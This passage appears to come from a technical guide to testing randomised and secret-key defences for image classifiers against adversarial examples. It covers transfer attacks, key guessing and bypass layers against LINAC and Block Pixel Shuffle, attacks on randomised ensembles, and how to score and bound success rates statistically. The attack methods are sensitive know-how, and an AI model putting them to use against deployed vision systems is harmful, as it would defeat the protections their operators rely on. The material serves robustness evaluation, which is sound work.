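Two other techniques take less compute because they need no extra training. With momentum, gradient directions that keep changing sign cancel out and persistent ones build up. Input diversity randomly resizes or shifts the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact alignment of pixels, which another network may handle differently. In the L∞ version below, μ sets how much of the earlier direction remains.

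```
v ← 0
repeat T times:
    total ← 0
    for each source model m:
        z′ ← random small resize or shift of z
        total ← total + gradient of L(θₘ, z′, y) with respect to z
    v ← μ · v + total / ‖total‖₁
    z ← project(z + α · sign(v))
```

If the defence also draws fresh randomness, the attacker resamples it for each gradient, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). Momentum and input diversity give the attacker no information about a different network, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that such techniques can weaken an attack. The attacker can use the validation models to test which ones help.

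### LINAC: a private key

A defence can also hide only a key and publish everything else, including the classifier's weights. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence for CIFAR-10, called LINAC. For every image, LINAC trains a small network to output each pixel's colour from its coordinates. A 64-bit key determines the network's initial weights and the order in which training visits the pixels. Training stops after ten passes, before the network has learned the image exactly. LINAC then discards the colours and gives the classifier the 256 values that a middle layer of the network computes at each pixel. The same image and key always give the same result.

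The simplest attack is to guess the key. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, testing each on 100 images with the defended classifier. Accuracy was above 93% with the correct key but averaged about 30% with wrong keys, the best of which reached 57%. Even that key was probably not much closer to the real one than the others, because if every wrong key had a true accuracy of 30%, luck alone would put the highest of the 100,000 scores near 50%.

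An attacker who finds the right key will recognise it because accuracy jumps to 93%. The protection depends on how many keys the attacker must try. A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, far too many to search given the computation each guess takes. But Rusu and colleagues generated theirs with the random number generator in NumPy, a common programming library, using the seed 42. This is harmless in a published experiment that discloses the key anyway, but in a deployed system, an attacker who tried seeds in order from 0 would find the key on the 43rd attempt.

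Rusu and colleagues next trained ten LINAC models from scratch, using the ten best keys from the search. They compared these with other source models, including two adversarially trained networks that did not use LINAC. The table gives the target's accuracy at L∞ ε = 8/255. PGD used 100 steps and ten restarts. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the target withstood all four attacks: PGD, a PGD variant that targets several wrong classes, AutoAttack, and Square (a random search that needs no gradients).

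| Source | Models | PGD | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1 | 85.99 | 81.91 |
| LINAC with other keys | 10 | 87.32 | 75.64 |
| LINAC changed to output an image, with BPDA | 10 | 56.00 | 51.17 |
| Network adversarially trained for L∞ | 1 | 60.97 | 54.97 |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 1 | 44.06 | 39.20 |
| All of the above | 23 | 41.22 | 37.04 |

The best source model for attacking Random Mask was the one most like the target. This did not hold for LINAC, where PGD on ten faithful copies lowered accuracy slightly less than PGD on a single undefended network. A tester who used only the standard recipe of the same defence with new keys would have reported 87% robust accuracy under PGD, even though another source model lowered it to 44%.

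Poor gradients are one likely reason, because the gradient must pass back through the small network's 320 training steps, where it can vanish or explode. The keys also seem to matter apart from the gradient problem. Square doesn't use gradients, yet the target still classified about 83% of the images correctly when Square attacked any one of the copies. The figure was 75.91% when an image counted as correct only if the target classified it correctly under the attacks from all ten copies.

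For these ten-model results, Rusu and colleagues attacked each source model separately instead of using the joint loss, and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled the target. That gives the attacker ten attempts per image, compared with one in the game of Sharad and colleagues. But none of the attacks looked for a single image that works across several keys, so the table doesn't show how well such an image would transfer.

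Adversarially trained sources also worked well against another key-based defence, Block Pixel Shuffle, which divides an image into 4 × 4 blocks and shuffles the pixels in each block with a secret permutation. PGD on an undefended source left this defence with 69.17% accuracy, while PGD on the two adversarially trained networks left 39.05% and 31.19%. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns, so changes that fool it probably affect patterns that other networks use. The two networks had also trained on extra synthetic images, which may account for some of the difference.

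AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for direct attacks, transferred poorly from the undefended network to LINAC, whose accuracy fell only from 93.08% on unaltered images to 92.77%. This is probably because AutoAttack usually stops as soon as it fools the source network.

### Bypassing the key

An attacker who has the classifier's weights doesn't need to imitate the secret transformation. Rusu and colleagues put a small trainable layer h in front of the target's own classifier f, in place of LINAC. They froze the classifier and trained only the layer's parameters ψ to make the classifications correct:

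ψ* = argmin_ψ E[L(f(h_ψ(x)), y)].

Rusu and colleagues called this a parametric bypass approximation (PBA). Building it requires the training data and the weights, but not the key or any queries to the defended system. For LINAC, a single convolutional layer from the three colour channels to 256 channels was enough. The resulting classifier had 95.35% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under PGD, so its gradients were usable. When they submitted its adversarial examples to the LINAC target, PGD lowered accuracy to 44.05%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 35.32%. One bypass model therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than all 23 source models in the table.

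PBA reduced Block Pixel Shuffle's accuracy to 0% at both L∞ ε = 8/255 and L2 ε = 0.5. There are over 20 trillion ways to rearrange the 16 pixels of a block, but each is a linear operation, so a linear layer can learn it without the attacker guessing the key. Under the L2 budget, the most damaging of the three ordinary source models had left accuracy at 69%, so a transfer test with only those sources would not have revealed the defence's failure.

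LINAC's 35.32% accuracy should also be read as an upper limit. Rusu and colleagues claim that the defence hinders attacks, not that the classifier is robust. At L2 ε = 0.5, PBA left accuracy at 61.23%, but the bypass classifier's decision boundaries looked much smoother than the real ones, so a closer approximation might find more adversarial examples.

### Copies that inherit misleading gradients

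A close copy of the defended model can be a poor source of transfer attacks even when the defence has no hidden transformation. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with large random noise added to the raw class scores, then removed the noise for testing. The table shows a Wide ResNet's accuracy under direct PGD attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss |
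|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With output noise | 94.38 | 88.07 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.30 | 47.95 | 48.61 |
| Adversarial, with output noise | 88.92 | 82.03 | 42.09 |

Park and colleagues suspect that PGD with cross-entropy gets stuck in a local maximum of the loss. The network must score the correct class far above the others to overcome the noise during training, so vanishing gradients could also explain the result.

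An attacker who trained a copy with output noise and ran cross-entropy PGD on it would mostly produce images that fail even on the copy. Submitting these images to a hidden target would make the defence look strong when the real problem is the attack. Step 3 of the procedure catches this problem, and changing the loss fixes it. An ordinary network is also worth including among the sources, because PGD can fool it with either loss. Cross-entropy PGD can also fail only partly, as the last row of the table shows. With both kinds of training, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while PGD with the CW loss lowered it by about 47, so cross-entropy PGD missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found with the CW loss.

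### Switching between variants

When a defence picks one of several variants of a network for each image, the attacker may have all the variants but not know which one will be used. Designers often test such a defence by measuring how well attacks transfer between pairs of variants.

In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested transfer attacks on random precision switching, which rounds a network's weights and internal values to a randomly chosen precision between 4 and 16 bits. They attacked an adversarially trained network at one precision and submitted the resulting images to the same network at another. The images were less effective whenever the precisions differed, whether by a little or a lot. They suggested that the rounding noise protects the network from perturbations made at another precision. Training with random precisions and keeping separate normalisation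 statistics for each made the attacks transfer even less well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, split a network into blocks and trained several alternatives for each block. With two blocks and 30 alternatives for each, the defender can combine 60 stored pieces into 900 complete networks. They argued that an attacker must find a weakness common to all the variants, which is strictly harder than attacking one fixed network.

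Wang and colleagues supported their claim that networks trained from different initial weights have different weaknesses by showing that PGD finds adversarial examples in different places for each network. But Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD also ends in widely scattered places when it attacks a single network from different starting points, so the scatter doesn't show that the networks' weaknesses differ. An adversarial image found on one network might still fool the others, and Wang and colleagues would have had to test it on those networks to find out.

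### Why weak transfer between pairs is not enough

One perturbation may fool all the variants even when attacks transfer poorly between every pair. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each use a different pixel. The score for the correct class is 0.08 + d₁ for A and 0.08 + d₂ for B, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes to those pixels. A classifier errs when its score is negative, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.12. An attack computed on A alone changes only A's pixel, so it doesn't affect B, and the same holds for an attack on B. But lowering both pixels by 0.084 has an L2 norm of about 0.119, which is within the budget, and makes both classifiers err.

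An attack on A alone changes only the first pixel, by −0.12. It lowers A's score to −0.04 and leaves B's at 0.08. An attack on B alone does the reverse, so neither attack transfers. But a joint attack changes both pixels by about −0.085, which stays within the budget and makes both scores slightly negative, so it fools the defence whichever classifier the defence uses.

In general, fooling all M classifiers of this kind takes √M times the L2 budget needed to fool one. Under an L∞ budget it takes no more than fooling one, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. A table of pairwise transfer can't show this, since each entry comes from an attack built against a single variant.

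Wang and colleagues tested a hierarchical switching defence with one block and five alternatives, which amounts to five separately trained networks. Even though the defence picked a network at random, targeted PGD with the CW loss produced the chosen wrong class 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With five alternatives per block, success fell to 81.2% for two blocks and 65.9% for three, but the three-block version also lost about four points of accuracy on unaltered images.

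Larger versions were harder to attack. Against the version with 900 combinations, the same attack succeeded 54.5% of the time and PGD with cross-entropy 51.1%. These attacks were targeted too, and an attacker who accepted any wrong class would probably have succeeded more often. Averaging ten gradients per step helped only slightly, and Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain from averaging more.

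Attacking one fixed combination was weaker than letting the combination vary between steps. Against dropout and Gaussian noise, however, attacking the base network with the randomness switched off worked about as well as EOT, because all the variants of such a defence are perturbed versions of that one network. A single source model may therefore be enough for a noise defence, but not for a pool of separately trained networks.

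Fu and colleagues also ran a joint attack, which computed gradients on the average output of all the precisions. In the other attacks on the switching network, the attacker used randomly chosen precisions. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Full precision | Random precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17 | 65.15 |
| PGD on the average output, 20 steps | 51.17 | 60.14 |
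| CW loss | 57.88 | 71.44 |
| AutoAttack | 47.18 | 54.56 |

The joint attack cut the defence's apparent advantage over the full-precision network from 14 points to 9. Fu and colleagues presented this as their adaptive test, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 points without averaging over the precisions, so the joint attack could have been stronger. Running the joint attack for 100 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference, leaving accuracy at 60.08%. A natural next test would be to run AutoAttack's losses and step rule on the average output.

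### Randomised ensembles and the limits of the average loss

Joint PGD can miss adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.10 instead of 0.12, the best joint step in the two-classifier example changes each pixel by about −0.071. Both scores fall to 0.009, so both classifiers are still correct and the tester records 100% accuracy. If the attacker uses the whole budget on the first pixel, A's score falls to −0.02 and A is wrong, so a defence that picks A half of the time has a real accuracy of at most 50%.

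PGD misses this attack because the average loss rewards partial progress on both classifiers, while accuracy depends only on which scores cross zero. If the defence chooses classifier m with probability pₘ, the attacker really wants to maximise

Σₘ pₘ · [fₘ(x + δ) ≠ y],

where the bracket is 1 if classifier m is wrong and 0 otherwise. This sum doesn't change under most small changes to the image, so it has no useful gradient, and PGD has to use the average loss in its place.

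Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argued that earlier tests of randomised ensembles were misleading because they used adaptive PGD, which follows the gradient of the expected loss. A randomised ensemble chooses one of several trained networks for each prediction. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the attacker can compute the expected loss exactly because the ensemble has a finite number of members. Sampling error therefore can't explain the attack's failure, and taking more draws would not fix it.

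Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed ARC, an attack that estimates the direction to each classifier's decision boundary and uses these estimates to update the perturbation iteratively, adapting the step size as it goes. In their experiments across several architectures, training methods, datasets and norms, ARC defeated ensembles that had withstood adaptive PGD. They concluded that randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than a single network with standard adversarial training. In CIFAR-10 tests where the defence chose each member with equal probability, a later version, ARC-R, outperformed ARC and the EOT forms of PGD, FGSM and CW.

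A tester can apply the same idea to a pool of source models without implementing ARC. The tester runs PGD on the joint loss, on each model alone and on some smaller groups, then keeps the image that fools the largest share of the validation models. Five source models form only 31 groups, so the tester can try them all. An image that fools two of five equally likely variants has a 40% chance of success, even if every attempt to fool all five fails.

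## Measuring success when predictions vary

A randomised defence can give different predictions for the same adversarial image, so a tester has to estimate how often each image succeeds and then decide how to combine the estimates into one score. Different ways of combining them measure different things, and can give scores anywhere from 12% to 88% for the same three images.

### A success probability for each image

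Let f_r(x′) be the class that the defence predicts for an altered image x′ when it uses draw r. The success probability of the image is

p = Pr_r[f_r(x′) ≠ y].

To estimate p, the tester submits the image m times, counts the k wrong answers and computes k/m. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/m). With 100 submissions and p = 0.4, it is about 0.05, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.3 and 0.5.

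Sharad and colleagues plotted these probabilities for 100 adversarial MNIST images per attack. When the defence only smoothed the images, each probability was 0 or 1. When it also added noise, many fell between 0 and 1. The 100 probabilities add up to the expected number of errors.

If the defence uses a fixed secret, r stands for the key, mask or training seed, and each new value of r requires another copy of the system. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, estimated p this way for undefended networks. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images on one network, then tested them all on 100 other networks that differed only in their initial random weights. The average p was 0.08, compared with 0.36 in a similar test with 100 CIFAR-10 images.

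These averages are low partly because the attack, a version of HopSkipJump, leaves its images very close to the source model's decision boundary. PGD using the whole perturbation budget would probably transfer better.

### Four measures of success

Suppose a test has three adversarial images with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The table applies four measures to each image and averages the results.

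| Measure | Value for one image | Average | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | p | 46.7% | An attacker with one attempt per image |
| Success against a majority vote | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 33.3% | A system that votes over many draws before it answers |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ | 88.2% | An attacker who can keep trying and needs one success |
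| Success on all ten draws | p¹⁰ | 11.6% | An attacker who cannot afford one failure |

Mean success matches the game used by Sharad and colleagues, which allows one scored attempt per image. Mean success is also the natural default for a defence that uses one random draw per answer.

The majority measure assumes a vote over a very large number of draws. A system that votes over five draws would be fooled 43.9% of the time on average, because it still misclassifies the image with p = 0.4 in 32% of cases. With 101 draws, the average falls to 34.0%. The threshold of 0.5 is also exact only for two classes. If p is 0.6 but the errors are spread equally over three wrong classes, each gets 20% of the votes and the correct class wins with 40%.

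Voting or averaging can raise or lower accuracy. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, first with one draw per image and then with the average output of 50 draws. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at L∞ ε = 8/255 under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, and their own.

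| Images | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.00 | 93.33 |
| DiffAttack | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Attack by Du and colleagues | 45.69 | 42.75 |

Averaging makes the defence more likely to give its usual answer for each image. This helps on images it usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, which probably explains why accuracy rose under the weaker attack and fell under the stronger one. The accuracy gap between the attacks grew from about 10 points to 19, so a test should use the same number of draws as the deployed system.

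Katzir and Elovici argue that attackers who cannot tolerate a failure are common in practice. Their example is a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition, who would not accept a 20% risk of detection. If the system checked ten pictures with independent draws, a traveller with an 80% chance of fooling it on each picture would have only an 11% chance of fooling it on all ten. Athalye and colleagues used a similar standard, requiring ten misclassifications out of ten.

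Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 figures suggest that attackers like this can predict whether a particular example will work on a particular target, although the paper concludes that they cannot and so have little use for transfer. The success probabilities had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.48 for that mean. Most examples must therefore have fooled either nearly all of the 100 targets or hardly any. An attacker who trained a few extra copies could tell these groups apart and submit only the reliable examples.

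A tester has to apply each formula to every image before averaging. Putting the mean of 46.7% into the formula for ten attempts gives 99.8% instead of 88.2%, because the mean greatly overstates how vulnerable the image with p = 0.1 is.

### Attackers who keep trying

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Their attacker resubmits the same image and sees only the predicted class. They tested this attacker against randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10:

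1. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and recorded the network's prediction for every copy.
2. They shuffled the predictions into groups of n and took the most common class in each group as one answer from the defence. With n = 100, this produced 1,000 answers per image.
3. They used these answers to estimate c, the probability that the defence classifies the image correctly. The probability of N correct answers in a row is c^N.
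4. They compared this with a version that used the same random seed, and therefore the same noise, for every prediction. They needed only one prediction per image from this version, because its answer never changes.

As the attacker made more attempts, the accuracy of the randomised version fell below that of the fixed-seed version, which stayed the same. This happened for every value of n tested, including 100, the number the designers of randomised smoothing used.

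Voting slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With two classes, an image that fools a single draw 40% of the time fools a majority vote of 101 draws about 2.1% of the time. An attacker who submits that image 100 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Lucas and colleagues used unaltered test images, so the decline came from errors that the noise alone caused. A tester who reports success over N attempts should therefore report the same measure for unaltered images. Otherwise, the score may consist mostly of errors that the attack did not cause.

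They also describe their result, the inequality c^N ≤ q, as guaranteed, where q is the fixed-seed version's accuracy. This is wrong for a single image and seed, because q is then 1 if the fixed-seed version gets the image right and 0 if it doesn't. If c = 0.9 and the chosen seed is one of the 10% that fail, q is 0, but the randomised version gives two correct answers in a row 81% of the time.

The inequality does hold on average. A randomly chosen seed classifies the image correctly with probability c, and c^N can't exceed c. Averaging over seeds and images gives

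E[c^N] ≤ E[c] = E[q].

A defender who fixes one seed may still do worse than this average. The risk is greatest if the same noise pattern causes errors on many images.

The comparison also favours the fixed-seed version by limiting the attacker to one image. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting that image to a deterministic system, but could submit a different perturbation each time, and any of them might work.

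### Which images to count

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compute robust accuracy over all test images. They compute the success rate of untargeted attacks over only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, and the success rate of targeted attacks over all images. Transfer tests sometimes use a third denominator, the images that fooled the source model.

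Suppose the target classifies 700 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. After the attack, it misclassifies 420 of those 700, and it still misclassifies the 300 it originally got wrong. Of the 700 attacked images, 600 fool the source model, and 390 of those also fool the target.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 720 wrong / 1,000 | 72% |
| Images first classified correctly | 420 / 700 | 60% |
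| Images that fooled the source | 390 / 600 | 65% |

The first result counts 300 errors that the attack did not cause. The third leaves out the images that failed to fool the source, so a very weak attack can get a high score. An attack that fooled the source on ten images and the target on nine of them would score 90%. Testers who report this figure should also report how many images fooled the source.

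Agreement between attacks can depend heavily on which examples are counted. Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of adversarial examples on two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds, and counted how often matching examples had the same result on the targets. For untargeted success, the results agreed 80% of the time. When they excluded cases where neither matching example fooled any target, agreement fell to 27%. These figures imply that the excluded cases were about 73% of the total, so most of the original agreement consisted of shared failures.

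If the success rate counts only images that the defence first classified correctly, a randomised defence complicates it, because which images qualify depends partly on a random draw. Suppose the defence gets an unaltered image right 80% of the time. The image has an 80% chance of passing a single check, and the defence will then misclassify it 20% of the time even if the attacker changes nothing. The tester can avoid most of this problem by classifying each unaltered image many times and keeping only those that the defence nearly always gets right. The tester has to select the images before the attack and should report how many were removed.

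In the ImageNet test by Sharad and colleagues, noise and 2×2 median smoothing gave higher accuracy on BIM images (62.49%) than on unaltered ones (57.00%) because the two percentages had different denominators. Accuracy also exceeded 57% for seven of the eight other attacks.

The 100 adversarial images for each attack were made from photographs that the network classified correctly, but the 200 unaltered photographs were not screened this way. The network was the MobileNet from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), and without a defence it classifies only 68.36% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

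A rough correction reverses the comparison. If noise and smoothing rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, nearly all of the 57% must come from the 68.36% that the network originally got right. The defended network's clean accuracy on those photographs would then be about 57/68.36, or 83%, and BIM would have reduced accuracy by about 21 points instead of raising it by five. Running the defence on the unaltered versions of the same 100 images would have measured this directly.

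### Uncertainty from images and from draws

The measured mean success depends on which images the tester chose and which draws the defence happened to make. For n images with m independent draws each, the variance of the measured mean is

V/n + W/(nm).

V is the variance between images of the success probability p, and W is the average of p(1 − p). More images reduce both terms, whereas more draws reduce only the term containing W. V + W always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean of p.

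Suppose a test has 300 images, 100 each with p = 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Then V is 0.109 and W is 0.140. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, around the mean of 46.7%. The interval for images alone is always ±3.7.

| Draws per image | Interval from draws | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 | ±5.6 |
| 5 | ±1.9 | ±4.2 |
| 20 | ±0.9 | ±3.9 |
| 100 | ±0.4 | ±3.8 |

Drawing more than 20 times hardly helps. Reporting only the interval from 100 draws would give 46.7% ± 0.4, but another sample of 300 images could easily change the result by three points.

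In a real test V and W are unknown, but the tester can calculate both intervals from the estimates p̂ᵢ = kᵢ/m. The standard deviation of the p̂ᵢ, divided by √n, gives the combined standard error. For draws alone, the standard error is

√(Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(m − 1)) / n.

Multiplying either value by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval. The second formula requires independent draws for different images. If each run uses one noise pattern or key for the whole test set, errors on different images may be correlated. The tester should then calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the runs' accuracies by the square root of the number of runs.

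Sharad and colleagues repeated their test on the adversarial images 200 times. The interval around their 62.49% from random draws is therefore at most ±0.7 points, but the interval from having only 100 images could be as wide as ±9.5 points. It is that wide if every image always succeeds or always fails, and narrower if many images have success probabilities in between. The clean figure of 57.00%, from 200 photographs, has an interval of about ±7 points. The 5.5-point difference could therefore be due to chance as well as selection.

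Adversarial examples made from the same image are not independent samples. In Katzir and Elovici's MNIST test, the standard deviation of p was 0.18 across all 100,000 examples, but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Using all 100,000 examples therefore estimates the average p only slightly more precisely than using 1,000, one from each image.

Bootstrapping gives similar intervals without a formula. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on face recognition with 216 pairs of photographs from one dataset and 156 from another. They drew a sample of the same size from the pairs, with replacement, recomputed accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which accounts for variation from the choice of photographs but not from retraining the defended model.

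In one test on 216 pairs, two defences scored 54.6% and 54.2%, a difference of one pair. For comparisons like this, the tester should use the same images for both systems, subtract the two success probabilities for each image, and compute the confidence interval from these differences. This removes the uncertainty that comes from some images being easier to attack than others.

### Choosing the number of repeats

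The right number of draws depends on the measure. For mean success, a short trial with about 20 draws per image gives estimates of V and W. The tester can then increase m until W/m is much smaller than V. If the number of submissions is the main limit, using more images with one draw each is better. In the example, spreading 6,000 submissions over 6,000 images would narrow the combined interval to ±1.3. With PGD and EOT, however, making a new adversarial example takes far more computation than retesting an old one, so using 20 or more draws per image adds relatively little computation.

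Estimating p for each image takes more draws. A 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 needs about 96 draws when p is near 0.5, and ±0.05 needs about 385. Majority votes are also less reliable when p is close to 0.5. For an image with p = 0.4, a majority vote over 21 draws would fall on the wrong side of 0.5 about 17% of the time.

Rare errors matter most when an attacker needs only one success in N attempts. An image with p = 0.01 has a 63% chance of fooling the defence at least once in 100 attempts, but 20 test draws would contain no errors 82% of the time. The number of test draws should therefore be several times N. Lucas and colleagues had 100,000 predictions for each image, so they could follow long sequences of attempts.

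Success on every draw is also hard to establish. An image that fools the defence ten times out of ten may have a p as low as 0.74, since an image with that p would pass the test 5% of the time. After 200 successes out of 200, the lower limit on p is 0.985. Athalye and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than ten draws on a single image, because their attack met the standard on essentially every image, which would be very unlikely if p were typically 0.74.

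### Scoring a lucky draw

Many attack programs check the image after each step and stop when the defence misclassifies it. Like repeated restarts, these checks give a randomised defence extra chances to make an error. If an image has p = 0.02 and the attack never raises it, the image would still count as a success 87% of the time after 100 checks with new draws.

Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random draw makes the defence fail. They save the adversarial images when the attack ends and test them separately with new draws. The paper that introduced DiffAttack reported 46.88% accuracy for the diffusion defence in the earlier table. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and tested its images this way, accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50. Lucky draws may account for some of the difference, but clean accuracy also differed slightly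 between the two tests, so the conditions were not identical.

Relying on a single prediction can also make a defence look too strong. AutoAttack chooses its final image from the original and the results of its component attacks, and accepts a candidate after one wrong prediction. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that this gave misleadingly high accuracy, because the chosen image was often classified correctly on later random draws. The paper proposes evaluating each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. With this change, AutoAttack gave results similar to 20-step PGD with ten draws per step.

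Even with the improved selection, the final score needs new random draws of the defence. If ten candidates each have a true success rate of 50% and the attacker tests each one 20 times, the best will appear to succeed about 67% of the time on average. The attacker should use one set of draws to choose the image, and the tester should use another to score it. If the defence has a fixed secret, the tester should score the image on separate target models that the attacker hasn't used for validation.

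### Transfer matrices and scores

When there are several source and target models, a transfer matrix shows how well each attack works on each target. The entry in row i and column j is the success rate of adversarial examples made on model i and tested on model j. The diagonal entries measure direct attacks. For a defence with fixed secrets, the models are copies with different keys or training seeds, and the entries off the diagonal estimate gray-box success. If predictions also use fresh randomness, each entry, including those on the diagonal, should be a mean over new draws.

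Shapira and colleagues summarise a matrix of M models in one number. Let Aᵢⱼ be the success rate in row i and column j. For source i, the transfer score is

Tᵢ = (1/(M − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Aᵢⱼ/Aᵢᵢ.

The overall score T is the average of Tᵢ over all sources. A value of 1 means that, on average, the examples succeed as often on other models as on their source.

One study compared two attacks on seven face-recognition models. Both attacks change features such as apparent age or pose, without limiting how much each pixel can change. On the dataset with 216 pairs, the study's own attack scored 0.76 and an earlier one, DiffPrivate, scored 0.43. One model, SwinT, kept 49% accuracy when DiffPrivate attacked it directly, but 90% to 97% when the examples were generated using convolutional networks.

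The ratio can mislead if it is reported without the two success rates. An attack that succeeds on 20% of images against the source and 16% against the target has a ratio of 0.8. Another that succeeds on 90% and 45% has a ratio of only 0.5, although it fools the target almost three times as often. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the target is easier to fool than the source.

Random errors on unaltered images distort the ratio further. Shapira and colleagues define success as 1 minus robust accuracy, which works well enough for their models because clean accuracy was at least 97.4%. But if every copy of a randomised defence misclassified 10% of unaltered images, an attack that changed nothing would have a 10% success rate on every copy and a transfer score of 1. Testing only on images that every copy reliably classifies correctly avoids this problem.

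## Checking whether a high score reflects a weak attack

High robust accuracy means either that few images have adversarial examples within the budget or that the attack missed the ones that exist. An altered image that PGD finds proves that the classifier can err, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

### Gradient masking

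A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead the attack to them. Suppose an attacker may raise one pixel value by up to 0.10. Classifier A gives the correct class a score of 1 for every allowed change. Classifier B does the same until the change reaches 0.06, where its score drops to −1. Both classifiers have a gradient of zero at the original image, so PGD starting there never moves. The tester records both as robust, although raising the pixel value by 0.06 produces an adversarial example for B.

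Rounding, overconfident networks and noisy draws can all mask gradients, but a network can also mask them without any of these. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoising network on adversarial examples, with a learning rate of about one millionth, for at most one pass through the data. Every part was differentiable. They combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one model at random for each prediction and each gradient.

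One of these ensembles kept 90.8 ± 2.5% accuracy (99% confidence interval) under AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images at L∞ ε = 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 score that Boytsov and colleagues cite from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, was 71.1%. They were documenting a failure of automatic testing, not proposing a defence, and a different attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to below 20%.

### Five checks

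The tester should run these checks with full access to the defended system, even if the gray-box attacker would lack some of it.

| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise ε | Accuracy falls to zero | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| 2. Raise the steps, restarts and draws per step (K) | Accuracy stops falling | Accuracy is still falling at the highest setting |
| 3. Compare white-box PGD with transfer | White-box PGD leaves accuracy at least as low | Transfer leaves lower accuracy |
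| 4. Run a gradient-free attack | It does less damage than PGD | It does more damage than PGD |
| 5. Fix the seed and attack the deterministic model | Accuracy is close to that of the random version | The two versions differ widely |

### Raising the budget

Once ε passes 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy to 10% on a balanced ten-class test. This limit also holds on average for randomised classifiers. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a working attack should bring accuracy close to zero.

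Boytsov and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for their models with the front end and for ordinary adversarially trained networks. As ε increased, the ordinary networks lost accuracy quickly, while their models lost it much more slowly. Their models still classified some images correctly at ε = 1, so the attack had failed on those images even though the limit allowed it to change them into any other image.

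The same reasoning applies to transferred images, because making an image grey doesn't require a gradient. A curve that does reach zero is weaker evidence about the attack's strength, because an attack can miss most adversarial examples at 8/255 and still succeed when the perturbation limit is ten times as large.

### Raising steps, restarts and draws

The tester raises each setting separately until accuracy stops falling. K needs its own sweep on a randomised defence, as the DRIFT results showed. Two papers from 2026 report very different versions of this check.

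*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tests a classifier built from simulated oscillators, which start in random states at each prediction. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) test a vision transformer that processes only selected parts of each image. Their evaluation includes an attack labelled EOT-PGD, with the same L∞ budget as the attack in the first paper, 8/255.

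| | Oscillator classifier | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
| Predictions at test time | Random | Deterministic |
| Steps | 10, 20, 50 and 100 | 1 |
| Starts | 5 | 1 |
| Draws per step | 5 | 2 |
| Gradients per image, at most | 2,500 | 2 |
| Accuracy without attack | 86.81% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51%, 76.10% | 29.1% |

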